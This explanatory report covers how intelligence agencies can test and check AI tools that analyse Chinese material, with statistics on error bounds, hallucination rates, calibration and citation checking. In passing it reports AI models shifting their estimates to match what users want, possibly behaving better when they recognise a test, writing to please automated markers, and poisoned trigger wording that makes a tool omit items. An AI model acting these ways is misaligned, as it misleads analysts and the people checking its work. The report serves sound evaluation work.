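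Marking thousands of answers by hand takes so long that testers often have another model do it. Allen and Peterson used GPT-5.2 to extract the conclusions from their models' responses, and had a research assistant check 46 of them. The estimates matched almost exactly in more than 97% of cases. Machine marking works well for numbers, but marking a summary or an argument requires more judgment, and a model may learn to write what a machine marker scores highly. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, and that its output might not match what the user wanted. An agency should therefore have linguists and China analysts mark a random sample themselves, including some answers that the machine gave full marks.

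### What makes China harder to test

Chinese officials and state media rely on set phrases, and a small change in one can signal a change in policy. If a speech calls for "reunification" with Taiwan where earlier speeches called for "peaceful reunification", an analyst needs to know that "peaceful" was dropped. A model trained on thousands of examples of the longer phrase might insert "peaceful" anyway. Testers can check for this with pairs of passages that differ only in one politically important word. The tests should also include euphemisms. For instance, when the Communist Party announces that it is investigating a general for "serious violations of discipline", the phrase usually means corruption, which a literal translation may not make clear.

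Testing is also harder because many questions about China have no agreed answer. Outsiders may never learn why Beijing dismissed a particular general, and specialists disagree about how much China really spends on its military. If testers use the agency's past assessments as the answer key, a model will lose marks for correcting an old mistake. It is better to leave disputed questions out of the accuracy score and have specialists judge whether the model found the relevant evidence and presented the competing explanations fairly.

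When specialists mark answers, two of them should mark the same answers independently. If they disagree on one answer in five, the agency shouldn't give much weight to the difference between a tool that scores 85% and one that scores 88%.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date. If China replaces a fleet commander after a model's training ends, the model may keep naming the old one, even when given a recent document that names the new one. Public benchmarks can miss this problem. Fewer than 2% of the questions in the first version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, November 2025) concerned facts that had first become public that year. An agency should report scores separately for events before and after the end of training, and include cases in which a new document contradicts what the model learned.

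### How many clean cases prove a low error rate

If a tool makes no mistakes in 100 test cases, its true error rate could still be several per cent. A short calculation gives the limit. Let r be the true error rate and n the number of independent test cases. The probability of seeing no errors is

(1 − r)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%. If the error rate were any higher, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. For small error rates, the solution is close to

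r = 3/n

If a tool makes no errors in a test, its error rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of cases. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 cases without an error, the error rate is probably below 3%, and after 300 it is probably below 1%. To show that a tool makes fewer than one error in 1,000 answers, the agency needs about 3,000 cases without an error. If each case takes half an hour to prepare and mark, that is 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one person's work.

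One error in the 3,000 cases raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the agency would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no second error, to get back below one in 1,000. Even a tool with a true error rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, would make at least one error in 3,000 cases about a quarter of the time.

The cases also have to be independent. If testers write 100 questions about each of 30 documents, and the model tends to understand a document either completely or not at all, they have closer to 30 independent cases than 3,000. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 10% rather than 0.1%.

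The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If 2% of purchasing notices are blurry scans, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 60 of them. Even if the model makes no errors on those 60, the agency can conclude only that the error rate on scans is probably below 5%. If the most secret purchases tend to appear as scans, the agency should test many more scans and report the error rate on them separately.

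### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The 3/n rule assumes that the documents a tool processes in use will resemble the ones in the test. This is reasonable if nobody is trying to fool the tool, but China may be trying to.

If one purchasing notice in a million contains wording that makes the tool leave out a missile contract, a random test of 3,000 notices has only a 0.3% chance of including one, so the tool will almost certainly pass. That result is correct for ordinary notices. But if Chinese counterintelligence discovers the wording, it can add those words to every notice it wants to hide, and the tool will fail on all of them. The attack works whether the weakness came from data poisoning or arose by accident in training.

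The agency needs skilled people who try to make the tool fail, with time to change their approach when an attack doesn't work, because more random cases won't solve this problem. If 300 independent attempts at one particular attack all fail, the agency can say that the attack, as its testers carried it out, probably works less than 1% of the time, but it can't give a figure for attacks that nobody tried. For a tool that reads material an adversary wrote, a report should therefore give the error rate on ordinary documents and separately list the attacks that testers tried, how long they spent and what worked.

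### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience is a public test of whether models decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. The original version had 6,000 hard questions with short, exact answers, covering 42 topics in business, law, health, science and engineering, software, and the humanities and social sciences. The models had no documents or web search and were told to answer only if they were confident. A second model marked each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The October 2026 version drops questions that had become too easy.

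The hallucination rate in this test is

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it fails to answer correctly, not among all questions.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in late October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

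A model with a high rate may still answer more questions correctly than the others. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it got about 12% wrong. The same subtraction gives approximate results for the two Google models.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
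|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

The best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Claude Fable 5.2 is clearly the best of the three. If analysts use the answers unchecked and a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, Argon scores 48 − 20 = 28, Carbon 58 − 50 = 8 and Fable 79 − 120 = −41. In that case, an agency would do better to ignore Fable's answers than to use them unchecked, even though Fable gives the most right answers.

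An agency should also test a model at the setting its analysts will use, because results can differ between settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium.

These results are only a rough guide to intelligence work. None of the test's six fields is military affairs or intelligence, and most analysts' tools will have documents to draw on. Only a test with documents can show whether a model that guesses freely from memory also does so when given a source.

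Figures from a model's developer need similar care. Fortune (2026) found that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis later gave the same model a rate of 50%. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other, but an official who saw only the 2% might think the model almost never makes things up.

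### Conclusions that change with the question

Allen and Peterson tested whether a model's conclusion changes when the user hints at the answer they want. They created price data for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. In the merged hospitals, they built in price rises of 7% to 10% in three departments and added no rise in the other three. They therefore knew that the right answer was an average rise of about 4.2% by the end of the period. Simple before-and-after comparisons gave the wrong result because the rises were gradual and the data included seasonal swings, random shocks and missing entries.

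They then asked 14 models from four companies to analyse the data, using three versions of the request. One asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Another said the user wanted to show that they do, and the third said the user wanted to show that they don't. They ran each version 30 times on most models and 15 times on Google's, which cost more to run. They repeated the test with a second set of data, for a total of 2,160 responses.

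The models that were most accurate when the question was neutral often changed their estimates the most when the user wanted a particular answer. When the user wanted to show no price rise, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply, although the data hadn't changed. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable. Allen and Peterson suggest that the same skill may explain both the accuracy and the instability. A capable model knows several defensible ways to analyse the data and is good at working out what the user wants, so it can choose an analysis that gives the user that answer.

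One objection is that "I want to show" can mean "make the best case for", as a client might ask a lawyer to do. In that case the model has followed its instructions. Allen and Peterson reply that a model could present the findings charitably without changing the estimate. Their reply is persuasive for an intelligence tool, because a reader who sees only the final number can't tell that someone asked for advocacy.

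The evidence that ability and stability trade off is weaker than the evidence that models shift. The 14 models came from four companies, and models from one company share much of their training, so they amount to fewer than 14 independent cases. The second dataset had the same structure, with shops in place of hospitals. It shows that the models weren't reacting to opinions about health care, but it doesn't test a different kind of problem. The models are also about a year old, and the task was statistical. Allen and Peterson don't claim that the trade-off would look the same in work that depends on judging unstructured evidence, as most intelligence analysis does.

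The experiment is still easy to copy. Testers could give a model one file of reports and ask it to determine whether China is preparing to blockade Taiwan, then to show that it is, then to show that it isn't. The model's estimate of the probability should stay about the same. If it doesn't, an analyst whose superiors favour one conclusion could get that conclusion from the model without noticing that the phrasing of the request had influenced it. The intelligence community's standards forbid letting a policy preference shape a judgment.

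### Calibration and the meaning of "likely"

Analysts rarely know for certain what China will do, so they report probabilities. A model that helps them has to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often events happen. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), gives testers a scale of seven probability ranges, each with two permitted terms.

| Terms | Probability |
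|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. An analyst could have good evidence that an event has only an even chance of happening. To avoid confusing the two, a report must not combine a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Testers need the same separation, because a model that writes "confidence: 90%" could mean either that the event is 90% likely or that the evidence is strong.

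Suppose a model labels 100 different events "likely" and 45 of them happen. ICD 203 defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance, so about 55 to 80 of the events should have happened. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because even if every event had only a 55% chance, 45 or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time. The model is overconfident, and its "likely" means something closer to "roughly even chance".

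The calculation assumes that the events are independent. If all 100 were predictions about one crisis in the Taiwan Strait, a single wrong assumption about Beijing's intentions could have made dozens of them wrong, and the result would be much weaker evidence about the model in general.

This error could change a decision. An official might be willing to move ships only if an attack were more likely than not. If the model called an attack "likely", that official would move them, even though the model's track record implies a probability below 50%. The agency could tell users to read the model's "likely" as an even chance, but only if the same pattern appears in a new set of predictions.

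Testers often summarise such results with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower is better. If the model had given each of the 100 events a 70% chance, its score would be

0.45 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.31

Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so these forecasts were worse than saying that each event could go either way.

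A calibrated model can also be useless. One that gave every event a 45% chance would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. A better model might give an 80% chance to 50 of the events, 40 of which happen, and a 10% chance to the other 50, five of which happen. It would be just as well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.125. A model could also improve its record by declining the hard questions. Under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so testers should count how often a model declines to answer.

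Comparing a model with past human judgments is harder than the ICD 203 scale of probability words suggests. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, an older article on the CIA's website, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers that found reasonable agreement on what "likely" and "probable" meant but none on "possible". A practitioner writing for The Cipher Brief thinks that analysts seldom consult the ICD 203 percentages and find them restrictive. That is one person's impression, but if it is right, "likely" in an old report may not mean the scale's 55% to 80%. For a fair comparison, the agency should ask analysts and the model for numerical probabilities at the same time.

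### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Forecasting tests remove the problem of leaked answers because nobody knows the answers yet. An agency could ask its analysts and a model how many Chinese military aircraft Taiwan will report near the island next week, or whether a named official will still hold office in six months. It would lock away the forecasts and calculate the Brier scores once the outcomes are known.

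Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *ForecastBench*, a public test with 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, including armed conflicts. On a sample of 200 questions, expert forecasters did better than the best language model. The models tested were from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to how they would compare with experts now.

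The method can be slow, and an agency that waits six months for results may find its supplier has already replaced the model. Testers can get faster results by asking about past events that happened after the model's training ended, but they then have to make sure the model can't find the outcome through a search tool or a document with a later date. Questions that resolve quickly also tend to concern routine events, and a model that predicts next week's flights well may be no good at predicting a blockade.

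### Why a good score may not carry over

A model with high general ability may still be unreliable at a particular task. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that models with strong results across many tests often guessed too freely, while the older and less capable Llama 3.1 405B had a better balance of right and wrong answers than several stronger models. The same is true of late-2026 models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second in Artificial Analysis' overall index in the same month that it had a 59% hallucination rate.

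A newer version can also get worse at one job while improving overall. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the overall index but lost 14 on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. Such a change would matter a great deal to an agency that uses a model to summarise Chinese documents, but the overall score would not have shown it.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Test questions tend to be tidier than real work, and a capable model may detect the difference. If it then works more carefully than usual, its score will be too high. Testers can reduce this risk by using real files with their usual clutter, submitting them through the software analysts use and mixing them in with everyday requests. If the model does better on obvious tests than on hidden ones, the agency should trust the lower score. Equal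 scores are somewhat reassuring, but the model may have recognised the hidden tests too.

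## Verifying an AI-assisted intelligence report

Even a tool that does well in tests will make some mistakes, so someone has to check each report it helps write before policymakers read it. ODNI's main standards for this check date from 2015, before language models were in use, but they apply to every analytic report, however an agency produced it.

### The standards for sound analysis

ODNI's directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, lists nine standards of analytic craft. Besides the rules on probability terms, four of them matter most for an AI draft:

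- Source quality: a report should describe how good its sources are, including their age, access, possible bias and possible role in a deception. A model may present a rumour and an intercepted order in the same confident tone.
- Evidence and assumptions: a report should separate what its sources say from what analysts assume and what they conclude. If a judgment depends on an assumption, the report should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.
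- Alternatives: a report should assess other plausible explanations and name developments that would make them more or less likely. A model can produce a list of alternatives on request, so the reviewer has to ask whether the evidence actually favours one over another.
- Argument: evidence and sound reasoning must support each judgment, and the report should acknowledge significant evidence against it.

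Under ICD 203, analysts should also explain how a major judgment differs from what they published before. This explanation is especially useful with AI, because a conclusion can change when an agency installs a new model or an analyst rewords a request, even if nothing has changed in China.

### What a report has to cite

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as ICD 206, requires a numbered endnote whenever a report names a source or a judgment depends on one. The endnote must let a reader find the source, and the report must describe any factors affecting the source's quality that bear on a judgment. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, including which matter most and which conflict.

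An endnote should cite "the most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. If a model summarises an article that quotes a Chinese spokesman, the endnote should normally cite the spokesman's statement, not the article or the model's summary.

In a crisis, an agency may issue a report without full sourcing if it reissues the report with sources within 30 days. By then, readers may have acted on a mistake in an AI-drafted report.

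ICD 206 didn't explain how to cite an AI tool, but ODNI's December 2024 standard, ICS 206-01, does for public information, commercial data and open-source intelligence. It replaced a 2017 version that wasn't public, according to Federal News Network, and that didn't mention AI, according to Pangea Research.

Zubic writes in *ICS 206–01* that an analyst should record an AI tool's name, version, relevant settings and measured performance, and the origin of its training data. In *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen told GovCIO Media & Research that analysts can now cite an AI system's judgments and scores, along with how the system determined them. If a commercial provider passes on someone else's data, the citation should also identify who created the data and what the provider changed.

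Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces one of the standard's examples, which records the full prompt an analyst used to ask a chatbot for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The record helps another analyst repeat the request. But it doesn't show whether National Geographic supports the chatbot's answer, so someone still has to read the articles.

Pangea Research explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source and its accuracy rate like a human source's record of reliability. The comparison is limited because a source in a Chinese ministry may be the only person who can report what a minister said, while a model that summarises documents usually adds no evidence of its own. Its track record shows how often its summaries are right, but analysts can confirm a particular summary only by checking it against the documents. It is also less clear how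 analysts should cite an agency's own model when it summarises secret intercepts, because the standard is about public and commercial material. ICD 505's separate rule on telling readers about AI use would still apply.

A reviewer should check that these rules are current. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of ODNI's list of directives showed no newer version of ICD 203, ICD 206 or ICS 206-01. But that copy can miss small changes. It gives only the 2015 date for ICD 203, although ODNI has since amended the directive to require annual training. *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the government's intelligence website, also says that the Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023. Larger changes may follow, because ODNI said on its own list in April 2026 that its policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

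### An invented report on a Chinese exercise

The following paragraph and all its sources are fictional. Suppose an AI tool drafted it for a daily report:

> China's Eastern Theatre Command began an exercise near Taiwan on March 3 with 42 warships, 75% more than in last year's exercise. Three news outlets report that the ships are rehearsing a blockade. The navy has also requisitioned 12 civilian ferries, which it would need to land troops. We assess with high confidence that China is likely to attack Taiwan this year.

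The reviewer splits the paragraph into claims that could be right or wrong separately, then opens the source for each one.

| Claim | What the source contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise began near Taiwan on March 3 | Satellite pictures show the ships gathering there that day | Correct |
| 42 warships took part | The pictures show 42 ships, of which 29 are warships and 13 belong to the coastguard | Wrong |
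| That is 75% more than last year | Last year's report counted 24 warships | Wrong: 29 is 21% more than 24 |
| Three news outlets report a blockade rehearsal | All three do, but they all quote the same anonymous post | True but misleading |
| The navy has requisitioned 12 ferries | An intercepted message asks a company which of its 12 ferries are available | Overstated |
| The navy would need the ferries to land troops | The draft cites nothing | An unlabelled assumption |
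| China is likely to attack this year | The draft cites nothing | A judgment that doesn't follow from the evidence |

A reviewer making a quick check would accept the number of warships, because the satellite report is about the right exercise and contains the number 42. The reviewer has to read closely enough to see what the 42 refers to.

The three news articles are an example of circular reporting. Tracing them to the most original source, as ICD 206 calls for, leads to a single anonymous post, which could be a forgery.

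The reviewer then considers other explanations. The exercise could be annual training, a threat meant to influence politics in Taiwan, or preparation for an attack. China might send more warships and ask about ferries in all three cases, so this evidence does little to distinguish between them. The draft also combines signs of two different operations, because a navy needs ferries to land troops but not to blockade an island.

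Next, the reviewer asks what the agency would expect to see if no attack were coming, and searches for it. One intercepted order tells the ships to return to port by March 10. The tool had found this order but left it out. Another report says soldiers at nearby bases are still taking leave, which the tool had never checked.

Finally, the reviewer tests the stated confidence. The draft puts a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, which ICD 203 forbids. The larger problem is the weak evidence for high confidence in an attack, which consists of an anonymous post and an ambiguous message. That evidence also covers only a few weeks, while the judgment covers a year.

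The corrected paragraph reads:

> China's Eastern Theatre Command began an exercise near Taiwan on March 3 with 29 warships, up from 24 last year. An anonymous post, repeated by three news outlets, says that the ships are rehearsing a blockade. The navy has asked a company which of its 12 ferries are available. The ships have orders to return to port by March 10, and soldiers at nearby bases are still taking leave. China is very unlikely to turn this exercise into an attack. We have moderate confidence in that judgment because the orders to return could be a deception. Cancelled leave or further requests for ferries would lead us to reconsider.

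The conclusion is now nearly the opposite of the first draft's, even though every source in that draft was real and on the right subject.

### From accurate claims to an accurate report

A tool can get nearly every claim right and still produce many reports that contain a mistake. If a report makes 20 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the probability that all of them are right is

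0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one report in three would therefore contain at least one error. For 95% of such reports to be free of errors, each claim would have to be about 99.7% likely to be right.

Claims in a real report are rarely independent, so a model that misreads one document may get five claims wrong. With the same 98% accuracy per claim, the share of reports without an error could be from 60% to 98%, depending on how the errors cluster. Clustering makes error-free reports more common but can make the others worse, because several errors from the same misreading may seem to confirm each other.

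Some errors also matter more than others. The judgment would have stayed the same if the invented exercise had begun on March 2, but the overstated claim about ferries made an attack look more likely. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the judgment and work back to the claims it depends on.

### How often citations fail

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the sources that AI systems cite support what the systems write. The researchers had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations on 130 research questions. They then fetched each cited page and had another model judge whether it supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed the factual check.

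Some of those failures may not be real errors. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, but also if the evidence for it was absent or uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been meant to cover them all. Results of such tests depend heavily on the method. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that found citation accuracy between 78% and 94%. Onweller and colleagues also tested models that are no longer the newest.

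Their comparison of short and long searches is more useful to an intelligence agency. When they allowed GPT-5.4 up to 150 searches and page visits instead of two, the share of its claims that passed fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were relevant, so a reviewer who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline. A tool that reads more Chinese material for a report may therefore need more checking.

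*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where such errors arise in three open-source systems. In these systems, several AI agents search, take notes and pass them to another agent that writes the report. The agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences. In one system, an agent that summarised several documents together made mistakes in 62% of sentences.

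In the three systems' final reports, the cited sources fully supported only 59%, 29% and 7% of the claims that needed a citation. Many of these failures were bad citations for claims that the agents' notes did support. One system sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original documents, which would break ICD 206's rule on original sources. In the weakest system, which ran on a small model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. It often invented a statistic and cited a source for it.

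Real numbers can also end up in the wrong place, as the 42 warships did. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 numbers that the agents' records didn't support. 47 of them appeared in the records but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only that a number appears in the source would therefore miss most of these errors.

People make similar mistakes. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a check of 15 claims in its own first draft, written by an author who had read the sources. Five failed, one because a source contradicted it and four because they were broader than the evidence. Fifteen claims are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the failures show that an agency should apply the same check to drafts its analysts write.

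A model can still hallucinate when it is given the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document they were given. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, although it had the lowest rate of guessing from memory among the models compared on AA-Omniscience.

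### Checking with a second model

Because checking by hand is slow, an agency might have a second model compare each claim with its source and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Hobbs and Hinson, who work for a company that sells such a checker, tested it on 29,320 claims from 11 public datasets. The checker had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, which is the average of the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported claims it caught. Guessing would score 50%. Its score on individual datasets ranged from 60% to 91%, so an agency can't assume the average would hold for intelligence reports. Hobbs and Hinson had an interest in a good result, but they finalized the software before the test and ran the test only once.

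The checker combines three models. Two of them, used alone, each caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 11% of supported ones. Those two rates are enough to compare the main ways of checking a report. Suppose a report has 20 independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer takes 10 minutes per claim, about as long as Hirsch and colleagues' human annotators took per sentence, and catches every error in the claims they examine.

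| Method | Reviewer's time | Reports that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 33% |
| Check five claims at random | 50 minutes | 26% |
| Check only the claims that a second model flags | 24 minutes on average | 12% |
| Check every claim | 200 minutes | 0% |

Random sampling is a poor way to verify a single report, because it usually misses a lone error. It is better for estimating how often a tool is wrong. An agency could get a fair estimate by checking five random claims from each of 100 reports.

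The second model does much better than sampling in this example and takes half the reviewer's time. But this result assumes that it catches two-thirds of the errors, and it may catch fewer of the subtle ones. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with citations from American court opinions and legal briefs. Verma left some citations unchanged, replaced the cited case in others, and changed only the page number in the rest. Fourteen model set-ups then judged whether the cited text supported the claim.

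The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, because they tended to accept any page on the right topic. Legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim. If a checker caught only 40% of errors, as several did with wrong pages in court opinions, 21% of the reports in the example would still contain an error.

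Stricter instructions helped the models catch more wrong pages but also led them to reject more good citations. The same trade-off appeared between models. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions but rejected 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of the valid ones but caught the fewest wrong pages. An agency should choose a stricter checker for a warning about Taiwan than for a daily press summary.

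*ScientistCrew* (2026) reports more encouraging results for an AI citation checker. In three repetitions, the checker caught every citation that the researchers had deliberately pointed at the wrong paper and raised no false alarms on the other citations. But these were planted errors, and a citation to the wrong paper is usually easier to catch than one to the wrong passage in the right paper.

A checker also needs access to the sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automated verifier agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish nonexistent sources from ones it couldn't reach. An intelligence agency would have the same problem if its checker ran on an unclassified network and the report cited secret intercepts.

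### Why two models may make the same mistake

A second checker helps most when it misses different errors from the first. If each checker misses 33% of errors, the two together miss about 11% when their misses are independent, but still 33% when they always miss the same errors.

Two models may share errors because their developers train them on much of the same public text. If hundreds of web pages wrongly place a Chinese missile brigade under the Eastern Theatre Command, one model may repeat the mistake and the model checking its work may accept it. Giving the checker the source document reduces its reliance on memory, but the two models may still share weaknesses. All of Verma's 14 set-ups, from three companies, were worse at spotting wrong pages than wrong cases. This shows that switching suppliers may not remove a weakness, though it doesn't prove that the set-ups missed the same citations.

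In Hobbs and Hinson's test, agreement between their two cheaper models was a good sign that a claim was supported. Both models accepted 5,911 claims with high confidence. Human labels confirmed 5,837 of these (98.7%) and marked the other 74 as unsupported. The 98.7% figure doesn't show whether the models shared more errors than chance would produce.

Adding models can also change the kind of error without reducing the total much. The company's checker generally counts evidence against a claim only if two of its models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the checker did about as well overall as its strictest model alone, wrongly rejecting fewer supported claims but accepting more unsupported ones. An agency that most wants to avoid false statements could instead have a person review a claim whenever any model flags it.

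The best second check on a draft may be ordinary software or a linguist rather than another language model. Software can compare every number and date with the cited passage, and a linguist can read the original Chinese. Both have weaknesses too, but they are less likely to share a language model's mistakes.

### Evidence that a draft leaves out

Citations let a reader check the claims in a report, but they don't show what it omits. In the invented example, even a careful check of the first draft's endnotes would not have revealed the ship order or the soldiers' leave.

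ICD 206 does little to expose such gaps. Analysts may add references to background material, but not solely to show how widely they searched. This keeps reports short, but a reader can't tell from the endnotes whether the analyst or the tool rejected an uncited document or never found it. But ICD 203 requires a report to acknowledge significant contrary information, so the reviewer has to look for it separately.

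An AI agent can miss evidence in several ways, each of which calls for a different check. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that find a useful document and ignore it, stop searching too early, or rely on the first or most prominent sources and overlook others that conflict with them.

To catch relevant documents that the tool found but didn't use, the agency can have it log everything it found. A reviewer can then read the unused documents, or at least those that a search for contrary evidence returns. The log won't include documents that the tool never found, so someone also has to run a separate search. Ideally, before reading the draft, that person writes down what evidence would count against its judgment. Searching for "blockade rehearsal" will mostly return material about blockades, so it may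 take a search for "return to port" to find an order that changes the conclusion.

Two separate searches also allow a rough estimate of what both missed. If both searches cover the same files, then

total relevant documents ≈ (found by the tool × found by the reviewer) ÷ found by both

Suppose the tool finds 12 relevant documents and the reviewer finds 10, with six in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are probably still missing. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every document is equally easy to find. If both tend to miss the same obscure documents, the real number missing is higher. The estimate also covers only documents the agency holds, so it leaves out anything China has kept hidden from the agency.

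### Time saved and time spent

Suppose a tool saves an analyst two hours of drafting on a report with 20 claims. At 10 minutes a claim, a full check would take 200 minutes, so the agency would lose 80 minutes. If the reviewer checked only the claims selected by a second model, the check would take about 24 minutes. Even after a one-hour search for contrary evidence, the agency would still save 36 minutes, but 12% of such reports would go out with an error.

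The 10-minute figure may be too high for an analyst. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators were graduate students who had to compare a sentence with everything an AI agent had read and choose between six labels. An analyst who could go straight to the right passage might need three minutes. An analyst's own draft also needs checking, so the agency should count only the extra time an AI draft requires. Agencies don't appear to have published figures for drafting or checking time.

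In this example, a full check is worth doing if it takes less than six minutes a claim, not counting any search for omissions. The agency can therefore gain a lot by making claims easier to check. It could require the tool to link every claim to an exact passage and show the original Chinese beside the translation. Hirsch and colleagues found that when the report-writing agent received excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes, the share of supported claims rose from about 65% to 70%, and the reports did not get worse.

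Sherman Kent, an early American authority on intelligence analysis, believed that an assessment that arrives too late is useless, according to an article in The Cipher Brief. In a fast-moving crisis, an agency could reasonably check only the claims behind the main judgment and say in the report that it hasn't checked the rest.

Drafting by hand also requires an analyst to read the evidence, and the analyst may then notice that the ships have orders to go home. This benefit does not show up in a calculation of minutes. A tool saves time largely by removing that reading, but a reviewer who has to search for contrary evidence must still do some of it. The tool can sensibly draft passages that each rest on one document, such as the ship count, while an analyst who has read the evidence writes the judgment.

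## Keeping analysts' reliance in line with the tool's reliability

Some analysts may stop checking a tool's drafts after it has been right for months. Others may refuse to use a good tool because one of its errors once embarrassed them. An agency therefore needs to know how its analysts treat a tool's answers, as well as how often those answers are right.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

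Trust is an attitude, an analyst's belief that a tool's answers are usually right. Reliance is behaviour, such as putting the tool's answer into a report. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, and depends on how accurate, secure and controllable it is for the job.

Asking analysts whether they trust a tool is a poor way to find out how they use it. An analyst an hour before a deadline may distrust a translation and use it anyway. Another may praise the tool in a staff survey but still translate every important sentence by hand.

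*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities. Automation bias is a common cause. Underreliance is the opposite mistake of ignoring a tool that is good enough for the job. Researchers call the tendency to underrely "algorithm aversion".

Relying too much on automation and relying on it too little have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, caused partly by failures in the Patriot missile's automated systems for tracking and identifying aircraft. The operators' organisation had routinely defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and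 Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### How often analysts accept right and wrong answers

An agency can measure reliance by tracking how often analysts accept the tool's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. One office accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A more cautious office accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

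| | Trusting office | Cautious office |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 855 | 720 |
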